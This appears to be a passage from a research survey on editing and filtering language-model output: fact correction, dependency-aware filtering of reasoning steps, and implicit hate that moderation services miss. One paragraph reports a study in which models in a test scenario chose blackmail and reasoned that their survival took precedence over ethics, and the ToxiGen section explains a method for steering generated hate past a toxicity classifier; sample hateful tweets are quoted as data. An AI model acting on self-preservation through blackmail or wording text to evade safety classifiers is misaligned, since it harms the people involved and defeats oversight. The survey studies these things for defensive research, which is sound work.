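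Local edits might still have fixed the remaining errors. Gao and colleagues also corrected 30 of the factual answers by hand until they judged every sentence supported, and these versions scored 88 for preservation. Fairly small repairs therefore existed for those answers, although RARR often failed to find them.

### Why a claim with a source can still be false

An edit can make a true claim false even when a source supports the new wording. One text that RARR edited said, correctly, that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search had found a page advertising the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and the editor replaced NBC with MeTV.

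Sources also go out of date. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the user asks who holds the office now. The same name is right if the user asks who held it according to the document. An editor therefore has to know what the user asked as well as what the evidence contains.

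The wording of a search can also affect the result. Gao and colleagues took the claim that California produces more peaches than Georgia or anywhere else. Searching with that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while searching with the neutral question of which state produces the most peaches found a newer article that named South Carolina. The first search would have left the claim unchanged with a good attribution score, whether or not it was true. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns of the same danger when one model both writes and checks a text, because the model can repeat its original mistake.

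### Replace, delete or qualify

The right edit depends on the type of error. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), trained students marked the factual errors in answers from three 2023 models and sorted them into six types. The team also built an editor based on this taxonomy, and both are called FAVA. The examples below are about the footballer Lionel Messi, and the last column gives each type's share of the errors made by Llama 2 70B, the largest of the three models.

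| Type | Example | Edit, according to the taxonomy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | He was born on June 12, 1987 (it was June 24) | Replace the phrase | 55.7% |
| Relation | He acquired the club PSG (it acquired him) | Replace the phrase | 2.8% |
| Contradicted sentence | He was never captain of Argentina | Remove | 19.9% |
| Invented | He is known for his "airplane kick" | Remove | 9.5% |
| Subjective | He is the best player in the world | Remove | 5.8% |
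| Unverifiable | He enjoys singing to his family when free | Remove or mark as unverifiable | 6.3% |

Replacing a phrase would fix the first two types, which make up 59% of the errors by Llama 2 70B and 47% of those by ChatGPT. For example, an editor can replace a wrong name or date with the right one. An invented thing, such as the "airplane kick", has no correct version, and giving it another name would only produce another invention, so the claim must be deleted. If the user had asked for Messi's best-known moves, the deletion would leave a gap that somebody has to fill with new material.

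An unverifiable claim, such as that Messi sings to his family every evening, may well be true. An editor can drop the claim or qualify it, but the qualification has to be true as well. Adding "reportedly" creates a new false statement if nobody has reported the claim, whereas "I found no source for this" is safe. RARR tends to leave claims unchanged when it finds no evidence for them, and some of these are made up.

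The error types are not always easy to tell apart. Mishra and colleagues say that no edit to a phrase can fix a contradicted sentence, yet deleting "never" fixes their example. Their annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60% of the time on the exact type.

In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) adapted the taxonomy to answers about company finances. They found the invented, subjective and unverifiable types too hard to tell apart, so they merged them into one. They also added separate types for wrong numbers and wrong dates, which matter more in an earnings report than in a biography. Their editor replaces wrong numbers, dates, names and relations, and only marks the rest. Merging the types makes labelling easier, but it puts an invented acquisition, which has to be deleted, in the same class as a plausible forecast without a source, which could stay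 with a caveat.

### Knowing where the error is and knowing the answer

Pointing out an error helps an editor less than one might hope. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found suspect claims by having a model answer the same request several times. If a claim appears in one answer but the others omit or contradict it, it is probably made up. They then had GPT-4o correct machine-written biographies under three conditions and compared the resulting sentences with Wikipedia.

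| What GPT-4o received | Factual | Non-factual | Declined to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biography only | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| The biography and a list of suspect sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The biography and a list of suspect facts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The 0.74 is the error rate after GPT-4o tried to correct the biographies without any flags, not the error rate of the drafts. Flagging sentences lowered it to 0.70, and flagging individual facts lowered it to 0.64. Sawczyn and colleagues correctly describe the change in the second column, from 0.23 to 0.31, as a 35.5% increase in factual content, but almost two-thirds of the sentences were still wrong.

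In this test, GPT-4o was told that a birth date was suspect but had no sources to consult, so it had to produce the correct date from its training. A precise flag is more useful than a vague one because a sentence may contain one false fact and three true ones, but the flag doesn't give the editor the correct fact.

Tan and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the editor gets a document containing the answer. On their financial texts, the share of claims that matched the source rose from about 40% to 91% with a small model they had trained for the task and with OpenAI's o3, but didn't rise with GPT-4.1 mini. The two high scores were possible because the errors were easy to fix. Language models had inserted them into correct answers, so the document contained the right value for each wrong date or figure. Errors that arise naturally may have no correct version in the document.

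The two tests differ in too many ways to show that evidence explains the gap, but an analysis by Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023), in *PURR*, is consistent with that explanation. They trained a small editor on about 6,000 texts that they had used a language model to corrupt. It took about 2 seconds per text, compared with 40 for RARR, and scored higher on the combined measure. Of 20 texts that still had little support after editing, they traced the problem in 16 to questions that missed a claim or searches that missed the best page, and in one to the editor.

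Gains are smaller on natural errors. The FAVA editor raised the share of supported claims in ChatGPT's biographies by 3.3 points, and in those of two weaker models by 4.4 and 9.3 points. When Mishra and colleagues asked ChatGPT to edit its own biographies, the share fell from 66.7% to 58.6%. It still fell, but by less, when they also gave ChatGPT documents.

Some recent editing methods blank out the suspect words before replacing them. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), for example, has a model fill the blank from retrieved examples, because filling it from memory could introduce a new fabrication. However, the model also receives the original sentence, including the blanked-out words.

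### When the editor changes what was right

A checker causes damage when it flags true claims. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how often this happens in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with European treatment guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. The researchers reviewed all 606 flags from the first round by hand, and a practising doctor confirmed that every claim they judged false was false.

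Only 284 of the flagged claims, or 47%, were false. The checker was wrong in 235 cases. Another 50 claims came from a different source, and 37 matched a different version of the guideline. An editor that acts on every flag would therefore make about half its edits to claims that didn't need correcting.

Rewriting also created errors. The checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers, but 27 of these were correct. The correction process had introduced 17 (35%) of the other 49. Even so, Masimov and colleagues report that the process reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, about a tenth of the earlier level. The checker also missed some errors. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims, and the estimated share of missed errors was 3.2%.

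*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to treat a flagged claim, using 916 answers that were supposed to stick to a given document. The first deletes the claim. The second tries to replace it with text from the document, and deletes the claim if that text fails a check. The third tries a rewrite first and falls back on the other two. The last column shows how many answers still contained something unsupported, as judged by a language model.

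| Treatment | Claims left in the answers | Answers judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text, or delete | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, or replace, or delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Deletion removes the most error but also the most content. Two other judges ranked the treatments in the same order but differed widely on the amounts. One found fault with 65% of the rewritten answers and another with 98%, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

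One example from the paper shows that deletion can remove a supported fact along with an unsupported one. An answer said, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The document mentioned the 15 years but not the arrest date. The program had treated the two facts as one claim, so deletion removed both. The rewrite kept "She could face 15 years in prison", and replacement kept the same fact by copying the document's sentence about it. In another case, replacement failed badly by substituting a sentence about a restaurant's menu for a remark about its atmosphere. In the table, this counts as a claim left in the answer.

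Much of the deleted content was sound. Where the researchers could compare the flags with human annotations, only 40% of the flagged claims overlapped a marked error. The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which the annotators had found nothing wrong.

Human reviewers found a similar problem with *FactCorrector*, which gathers the evidence on all the claims in an answer before rewriting it. In 30 answers, it corrected 67.4% of the false claims but fully preserved only 60.9% of the true ones. The average answer had 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. By the reviewers' figures, the system fixed about 1.6 false claims per answer and failed to preserve about 1.2 true ones. That may be worthwhile if the false claim is a drug dose and the lost one is a remark about the drug's history, but not if the false claim is the remark and the lost one is the dose.

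### Editing compared with writing from the evidence

If an editor has good evidence, it might seem simpler to write a new answer from that evidence than to correct the draft. None of these studies fairly compared the two approaches by giving one model the same evidence twice, once with the draft and once without it.

*FactCorrector* comes closest to comparing local correction with regeneration. It includes a rival method that revises a draft using evidence about the user's question as a whole, without a list of false claims. This method must rely on that evidence instead of its own knowledge, but because it starts from a draft, it is a loose rewrite and not a regeneration. On everyday questions answered with Llama 3.3, it raised the share of supported claims from 78% to 96%, almost the same as the 97% that *FactCorrector* reached with its list.

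The methods differed far more on claims that were already true. The researchers gave each method 100 true claims, and another model judged whether each output kept the original meaning. Across three revising models, the loose rewrite kept the meaning in 6% to 13% of cases, and the targeted method in 60% to 87%. A claim with a changed meaning may still be true, but it replaces the user's correct answer with a different one.

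Small edits are also easier to check. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) made one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as in how certain or frequent something was, and asked four language models whether to approve the result. In one condition the rest of the passage stayed the same, and in the other a model reworded it.

| Judge | Wrongly approved, rest unchanged | Wrongly approved, rest reworded |
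|---|---|---|
| First model | 45% | 79% |
| Second model | 0% | 23% |
| Third model | 16% | 78% |
| Fourth model | 1% | 35% |

All four models missed the change more often when other words had changed too. A checklist of things to look for reduced the errors in reworded passages to 24% for the first model and to about 1% or less for the others. A local edit is therefore easier to review, as long as the reviewer reads for meaning. The similarity scores that Frias tested are instead weak at catching small edits, and barely change when a single word reverses an instruction.

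### When one claim can change alone

All these editors depend on being able to judge each claim separately and change it without touching the others. This is possible, for example, when an answer lists the daily doses of five drugs and gets one of them wrong by a factor of ten. The right dose is in a reference table, the other four lines don't mention the drug, and replacing one number makes the list correct. Many statements in medical guidelines can be corrected in the same way, because one can check a threshold or a drug class against a particular row of a table. If a later line used the wrong dose to work out how many tablets to buy, that line would need changing too. Checking each dose also wouldn't catch a list of correct doses that misleads by leaving out a dangerous interaction.

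The assumption that the rest can be kept is doubtful when a sentence is about the wrong person or event. One text in the study by Chen and colleagues contained the claim that James Marion Sims, a nineteenth-century American surgeon, performed the first caesarean section, in the United States in 1846. The evidence mentioned an operation in Switzerland in 1500 and another in 1610. The editor changed the year to 1610 and the country to the UK but kept Sims, which dated the operation to two centuries before he was born. The automatic attribution score still rose from 0.00 to 0.20.

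The name, the year and the country in that sentence all describe one event. If the evidence points to a different event, all three have to change, which leaves little of the original except its topic. Huang describes the same difficulty while a model is still writing. Once the model has named the wrong person, adjusting the words that follow may produce a fluent sentence about that person, but returning to the point before the name or looking up a new source can change who the sentence is about.

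## Faulty reasoning: when other claims depend on the wrong one

Correcting one claim isn't enough when other claims follow from it. In an invented example, a model calculates how much medicine a parent should give a 20 kg child. It uses a dose of 15 mg per kg, which comes to 300 mg, or 6 ml of a syrup containing 50 mg per ml. A fact-correction editor looks up the drug and changes the 15 to the correct figure, 10. The dose per kg is now right, but the parent still measures out 6 ml instead of 4 ml.

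There is a dependency between two claims when one follows from the other or makes sense only with it. The case against editing such claims separately goes like this:

1. A derived claim is justified by the earlier claims it comes from.
2. If an editor deletes or changes one of those claims, the derived claim loses its support.
3. A checker that looks at one claim at a time may still pass the derived claim, because it is true or because no source mentions it.
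4. A text can therefore consist of acceptable claims and still be a bad argument.

The second premise is the most doubtful, since a conclusion can survive a change in what it rests on.

### When the premise changes and the conclusion stays

Gao and colleagues tested their fact-correction editor, RARR, on chains of reasoning. One chain gives the highest point of Mount Wycheproof, in Australia, as 70 metres and the height of Everest, which Edmund Hillary climbed, as 8,848 metres. It ends, "So Mount Wycheproof would be a breeze for Edmund Hillary."

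If a source gave the height as 150 metres, an editor could change the number and keep the conclusion, but if it gave 7,000 metres, the editor would have to remove the conclusion too. The conclusion depends on the height in both cases, so someone has to redo the reasoning to find out whether it still holds. Deleting the sentence about Everest is harder to judge, because readers who know who Hillary was don't need it, but anyone else would be left with an unsupported conclusion.

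RARR failed on a similar passage, about whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five. The passage said he has five fingers on each hand and concluded that one hand was enough. RARR found a source that says he has four, and changed the number but not the conclusion. The edit corrected the false premise and improved the passage's attribution, but it made a valid argument invalid, because four fingers are too few to count to five.

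Gao and colleagues also had a language model answer yes/no questions from such passages before and after editing. Accuracy fell by up to 2.6% with the three editors they tried. They suspect that misleading search results caused the drop, and add that RARR doesn't revise later steps that no longer follow after an edit.

### Judging claims in order

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, distinguish two standards. An answer has independent factuality if every claim in it is true. It has coherent factuality if its claims, in the order *y*₁, …, *yₙ*, meet this condition for every *i*:

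- *yᵢ* is deducible from *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁, the question and accepted background knowledge.

"Deducible" is left without a formal definition because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. What counts as background knowledge also varies. One can usually take it for granted that √2 is irrational, but not in a proof of that fact. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) uses this proof to illustrate dependency. The step "*p*² is even" is valid only if the earlier line *p*² = 2*q*² is still there.

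Rubin-Toles and colleagues give a longer example. The points (2, −5), (*p*, −14), (*p* + 2, −17) and (13, *q*) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find *p* + *q*. The model's answer had eight steps, shortened here:

1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(*p* − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(*p* − 2).
4. So *p* = 8.
5. The slope is also (*q* + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (*q* + 5)/11.
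7. So *q* = −16.5.
8. So *p* + *q* = −8.5.

Step 7 is wrong because the model forgot to subtract 5. The correct value of *q* is −21.5, which makes the total −13.5. A filter that judged each claim separately removed the two wrong steps, but it also removed step 2 and kept step 3. Without step 2, "these" in step 3 refers to nothing, and a reader can't see where −9/(*p* − 2) came from. The remaining claims are all true, but they no longer form a proper argument. Rubin-Toles and colleagues' filter kept both steps 2 and 3. It dropped step 4, which was correct, but none of the remaining steps needs it.

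An editor can repair this answer locally by correcting *q* in step 7 and carrying the new value into step 8, which changes only a few numbers. Correcting step 7 alone would leave the total wrong. A small edit can still work when other claims depend on the wrong one, but it has to cover those claims too.

The definition also implies that any opening part of a coherent argument is itself coherent, because no step relies on a later one. Cutting the answer off just before step 7 therefore leaves it coherent, but deleting a step from the middle may not.

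### Removing a claim and whatever rests on it

The filter relies on a deducibility graph, a diagram with one point for each claim and an arrow from each claim to those that rely on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims from which one can reach it by following arrows. The filter works as follows:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims.
2. GPT-4o draws the graph. Its instructions are to add an arrow wherever one claim uses another, even wrongly, so that claims derived from a mistake are connected to it.
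3. GPT-4 answers the question five more times. The fewer of these answers support a claim, the higher its risk score. In one version, half of the score comes from the claims derived from it.
4. A program drops every claim whose risk is above some threshold.
5. It goes through the remaining claims in order and drops any that has lost an ancestor.

A low threshold removes almost everything and a high one almost nothing. To choose it, Rubin-Toles and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from examples with known results. They take *n* problems with answers that people have checked, and find the risk level at which each filtered answer first goes wrong. With 50 problems and a permitted error rate *α* of 0.1, the cut-off is the fifth lowest of these levels, which would let errors through in four of the 50 answers. If new problems come from the same source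 as the old ones, then:

- 1 − *α* ≤ P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

With these numbers, the filtered answer will be free of false and unsupported steps 90% to 92% of the time. The 90% limit holds even if the graphs are poor, but the 92% limit requires sound graphs and assumes that every original answer contained an error.

The guarantee holds on average over many problems, not for each answer separately. It also doesn't ensure that answers are useful, since an empty answer has no errors. On competition mathematics problems, though, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85%. Hittesdorf and colleagues report that at stricter settings, above 90%, the original scoring method can remove nearly 60% of the true claims. They trained a scoring rule that kept up to 141% more.

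The graphs also have to be good enough for the guarantee to hold. Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs with graphs they drew by hand. GPT-4o's graphs differed from theirs by 1.8 changes on average, and all ten met the guarantee's conditions. Llama 3.1 70B's graphs differed by 10.7 changes on average, and only four of ten met the conditions. GPT-4o also performed poorly on long answers.

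A filtered output may be free of errors but lack the final answer the user needs. At the 90% setting, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer. Someone who asked for *p* + *q* and received only the sound steps would still have to finish the problem.

### Finishing what the filter left

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore gave the filtered answer back to the model as "starter work", along with the original question, and asked for a complete solution. This is a form of partial regeneration. A new answer counted as correct only if all its new claims and reasoning were correct. The table gives the share of answers with errors.

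| Permitted error rate (*α*) | Original answers | Completed from a coherent part | Completed from claims filtered one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 10.88% | 16.56% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 14% | 18.84% |

At the strictest setting, the coherent starter work removed almost two-thirds of the errors, while the other kind was barely better than no starter work. This is probably because models, like people, have trouble building on steps when the reasoning that led to them is missing. Consistent with this explanation, when GPT-4o graded filtered answers in a separate test, it reported non-existent errors in 17% of the coherent ones and 32% of the others.

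Regenerating from the request alone would probably give about 28% errors again, since the same model would be answering the same questions. But the comparison somewhat favors the filter, which had five extra answers to learn from. A simple vote among those answers might also have brought the error rate below 28%. The test may also have been small. If it used 50 problems, like the calibration set, the gap between 10% and 26% is eight problems.

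The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such problems, but about 19% of the 202 GPT-5 mini solutions that Hittesdorf and colleagues used still contained at least one error.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, that removing steps from a finished answer can do more harm than good. They compared the filter with a method that checks the risk after each new step and stops the model as soon as the risk exceeds a calibrated limit. In both cases, the model could then reason further before answering. The paper's percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers to school-level maths questions.

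| Model | Questions | Correct originally | Correct after filtering | Correct after stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 257 | 106 | 320 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50 | 23 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 50 | 33 | 10 | 28 |

Filtering Llama's answers fixed 30 wrong ones but spoiled 181 right ones. Stopping early did much better, though it still left the smallest model with five fewer correct answers, because it fixed 10 of 17 wrong answers and spoiled 15 of 33 right ones. The paper counts this as a gain because it subtracts the share of right answers spoiled from the share of wrong answers fixed. On harder competition problems, filtering lowered the number of correct answers for all three models and stopping early raised it.

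These results are hard to reconcile with the fall from 28% to 10%. The models are much smaller than GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues took their reference answers from further model reasoning, so "correct" is approximate. The filter may also have left too few claims to build on, as coherent claims seem to help only if enough of them remain. On another set of questions, the filter kept an average of 17% of the claims and often kept none.

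### Why biographies are different

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to draw deducibility graphs for machine-written biographies. They found the graphs "nonsensical", with cycles in which claims relied on themselves, and they attribute this to the lack of inherent direction in such texts. For example, a politician's place of birth and her law degree don't follow from each other. An editor can correct either fact without changing the other, which suggests why correcting one claim at a time suits biographies.

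This was a brief observation about one dataset, and biographies do contain some dependencies. If an editor corrects a novelist's year of birth, her age when she published her first book may have to change too. Still, a success rate measured on biographies is a poor guide to how well the same editor would handle a diagnosis or a legal argument.

### Correcting one step and letting the model continue

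One can correct the first mistake and have the model rewrite everything after it, instead of repairing each later claim. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about internet standards. In one example, a model gave the wrong title for a standard, then "looked it up" by inventing a web page with the same wrong title. It wrongly concluded that the standard hadn't replaced an older one.

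The researchers took 40 chains of reasoning that led to false answers and located the first false statement in each. OpenAI's o3 then wrote a correction in the style of the model's own thoughts, using phrases like "Hmm...". The researchers inserted the correction before, at or after the false statement, deleted everything after the correction, and had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 continue from there.

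The model adopted 71.83% of the inserted statements, but only 22.5% of the attempts to correct a false answer succeeded. Earlier insertions had more effect than later ones. The model sometimes rejected the correction and sometimes accepted it but then made a different mistake. The false chains in the wider study averaged about seven false claims each, so a model that is weak on a subject can make many other mistakes. This was a small test of one fairly small model, and newer models may respond better to corrections.

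A correction may also work badly because it doesn't fit the model's own line of thought. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied a test scenario in which models can resort to blackmail. The researchers tried to discourage this by inserting sentences into the reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The handwritten ones often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and inserted one with the intended meaning. This had a larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

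The model may also rewrite a step after it has been deleted. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to regenerate the text before an idea stayed out of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, but removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out the plan influenced the decision more. Deleting the alarming remark about survival would have made the reasoning look better without making blackmail much less likely.

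### Branching at the first violation

A system can also check each step as the model writes it, before later steps depend on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes such a system for scientific problems. It checks each new statement against physical laws and the steps it has already accepted. If a statement fails, the system keeps the accepted steps and generates a different continuation.

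In their example, about an object on a slope, the model states that the normal force does work. The normal force is the surface's push on the object at right angles to the surface, so it does no work on an object sliding down a fixed slope. The system discards that statement and has the model continue from the accepted steps, so no later calculation can use the mistake.

On a set of physics problems, the system raised accuracy from 45.8% to 50.1% and the share of scientifically valid reasoning from 76.8% to 91.7%. It averaged 2.16 generation attempts and about 16 checks per problem. But a version without the dependency graph did better on both measures, at 53.1% and 92.1%. On these figures, the benefit came from checking steps early rather than from the graph.

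The paper calls for some caution. It gives GPT-4's accuracy on the physics problems as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another. Mo and colleagues also repeat Rubin-Toles and colleagues' observation about biographies almost word for word, so it shouldn't count as a second finding.

### Reasoning with no single faulty step

All these methods work only if there is a wrong step to find. Macar and colleagues also studied reasoning that went wrong without an obvious wrong step. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model continue it 100 times.

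The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the old reasoning was kept, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no jump at one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. An editor checking such reasoning might find nothing false to delete, and cutting it off halfway would still leave part of the bias.

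## Implied hostility and slanted framing: harm without an offensive word

A text can do harm even when an editor finds no rude word, false number or bad calculation to mark. Suppose a manager asks a model to sum up the year of Dana, who is good at her job, and the summary contains these sentences (all invented):

| Kind | Sentence | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | "Dana was on time on Tuesday." | She is usually late |
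| Presupposition | "Dana has stopped ignoring her emails." | She used to ignore them |
| Framing | "Dana burned through £500 on train tickets." | She wastes money |
| Misleading omission | "Two customers complained about Dana." | She is bad with customers (in fact, her colleagues averaged seven complaints each) |

An implication is something readers infer, in this case from the writer's choice to mention Tuesday. The writer can cancel it without contradiction by adding "as always". A presupposition is something a sentence assumes even when negated. "Dana hasn't stopped ignoring her emails" still assumes that she ignored them. Framing here means the choice between descriptions of the same fact, such as "burned through £500" and "spent £500". A misleading omission leaves out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. Readers who don't know the figures for the rest of the team can't detect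 the omission by rereading the sentence about complaints.

These kinds overlap, and many scholars use "framing" more broadly. *JANUS* (2026), a work on language model text that is factual but distorting, follows a tradition in which framing includes the selection of facts as well as their wording. It also draws on research into paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

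### The synonym test

To test whether the harm is in the wording, one can replace each word with its most neutral synonym. If the harmful message remains, the wording isn't the cause. "A couple of clients expressed dissatisfaction with Dana" is as damaging as the original, and "Dana has ceased to disregard her emails" still implies that she used to disregard them. But replacing "burned through" with "spent" removes the reproach, so that sentence needs only the kind of edit that works for separable insults.

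The test shows only that synonyms won't fix a message, so a message that survives it may still be easy to repair. An editor can remove the accusation by changing "has stopped ignoring" to "answers", which isn't a synonym.

Recognising implied hostility also requires knowing what the words mean. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) sort implicit hate by how writers disguise it: abbreviation, pun, argot, idiom, irony or metaphor. "WPWW", for example, stands for "White Pride World Wide". "Little fairy" was once a Chinese term for a beautiful woman and is now a common misogynistic phrase online. In these cases the hostility is in a particular term, and deleting it may be enough. But a list of swear words is unlikely to include "little fairy", and an editor who takes it for a compliment won't know to delete it.

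### Six kinds of implicit hate

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 22,584 tweets for studying coded or indirect hate speech. They started with 4.7 million tweets from American hate groups' accounts and removed those that a program classed as offensive or that contained a listed slur or swear word. Crowd workers then separated hateful tweets from harmless ones, and trained assistants sorted the implicitly hateful ones into six classes. The last column gives the share of each class that the team's best classifier mislabeled as harmless.

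| Class | Example | Tweets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist." | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | Praise for Hitler and a promise that Germany will rise again | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | A rhetorical question about Black people in Chicago killing each other | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." | 863 | 12.3% |
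| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 666 | 5.5% |

The example of inferiority language easily passes the synonym test, because "It is no accident that the most pleasant areas have mostly white residents" carries the same message. The demand to end non-white immigration differs in being hardly implicit. It states a hostile position in polite words, so the hostility can't be removed without deleting the position itself.

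"Implicit" often means only that a text contains no word from a list. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked three collections of posts against 1,830 slurs and swear words. In one collection, 2,163 of 2,927 abusive posts (74%) contained none of them. The share was 46% in another and 2% in the third, whose creators found posts by searching for terms from a hate speech dictionary. A word filter can therefore miss most of the abuse in a collection, but the share it misses depends on how researchers gathered the posts, so these figures don't measure how much abuse it would miss online.

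Classifiers in 2021 often got these tweets wrong. A version of BERT, a small language model that the team trained on the collection, was right 78% of the time, and Perspective, the toxicity service described earlier, was right 64% of the time. The paper's figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that labeled every tweet harmless would have been right about as often as Perspective.

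The differences between the six classes may partly result from how the team built the collection. The three classes with the lowest miss rates were rare at first. There were only 57 threats, for example. ElSherief and colleagues enlarged these classes with tweets picked out by a classifier and posts from other collections. They warn that examples found by a classifier may be easier to classify.

They also examined 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed. In 19% of them, the harm came from the relation between two harmless statements, as in "I like him and he's white". In 25%, it depended on how the writer presented a person or group, as in the headline "three Muslims convicted". Deleting "and he's white" would repair the first example, and changing "Muslims" to "men" would repair the second if the crime had nothing to do with religion. Making the second edit requires knowing about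 the crime, because the same headline could be fair reporting of a conviction for religious violence.

### Writing around a detector

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write implicit hate on a much larger scale. Each prompt gave the model example sentences about one of 13 minority groups, either hateful or harmless, and it wrote more of the same. This produced 274,186 statements, half intended to be toxic and half benign, and 98.2% of them contain no slur or swear word. One toxic example describes a group as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". People judged 94.5% of the toxic examples in a test sample to be hate speech.

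For 14,174 of the statements, the team used a method called ALICE, which steers the model against a toxicity classifier. When the prompt is hateful, ALICE rates each possible next word by a sum of two parts:

- score = 0.5 × log *P*(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log *P*(text so far is harmless, according to the classifier)

A word scores highly if it fits a hateful text and also lowers the classifier's estimate that the text is hateful. The output can then be hate speech that the classifier doesn't flag. Sometimes the steering makes the text harmless instead, and Hartvigsen and colleagues note that the method can also detoxify text.

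An automatic repair program that keeps editing a hateful draft until its toxicity score falls below a limit is doing something close to what ALICE does. It may remove the hostility, or it may find a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise. The score falls below the limit in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### What commercial services miss

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation services that companies can pay for or use for free. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four text datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The table compares implicit hate from *ToxiGen* with the more explicit comments in the Civil Comments dataset.

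| Service | Implicit: hate missed | Implicit: harmless text flagged | Explicit: hate missed | Explicit: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% (probably 54%) | 5.6% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

The 33.2% for OpenAI looks like a mistake. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, the service's accuracy of 70.3% and false alarm rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54%. If so, all five services missed between a third and three-quarters of the implicit hate, and each missed more of it than of the explicit hate.

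*ToxiGen* is a hard test because its text is machine-generated and some of it was designed to fool a classifier. But the services also missed 22% to 55% of the hate in a stereotype-focused collection of social media posts written by people.

Google's low miss rates come with many false alarms. Its service flagged 385 of 400 *ToxiGen* statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. If an editor trusts such a service, the easiest way to make a harmless text pass may be to delete the mention of Jewish people, which damages the text without removing any harm.

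The 75.4% figure understates how well Perspective separates hateful statements from harmless ones. Given one of each from *ToxiGen*, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Many hateful statements scored higher than harmless ones but still fell below the limit *h*. An operator could catch more of them by lowering *h*, but this would also cause more false alarms. All these results date from 2024, and newer services may do better.

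### Changing "you" to "they"

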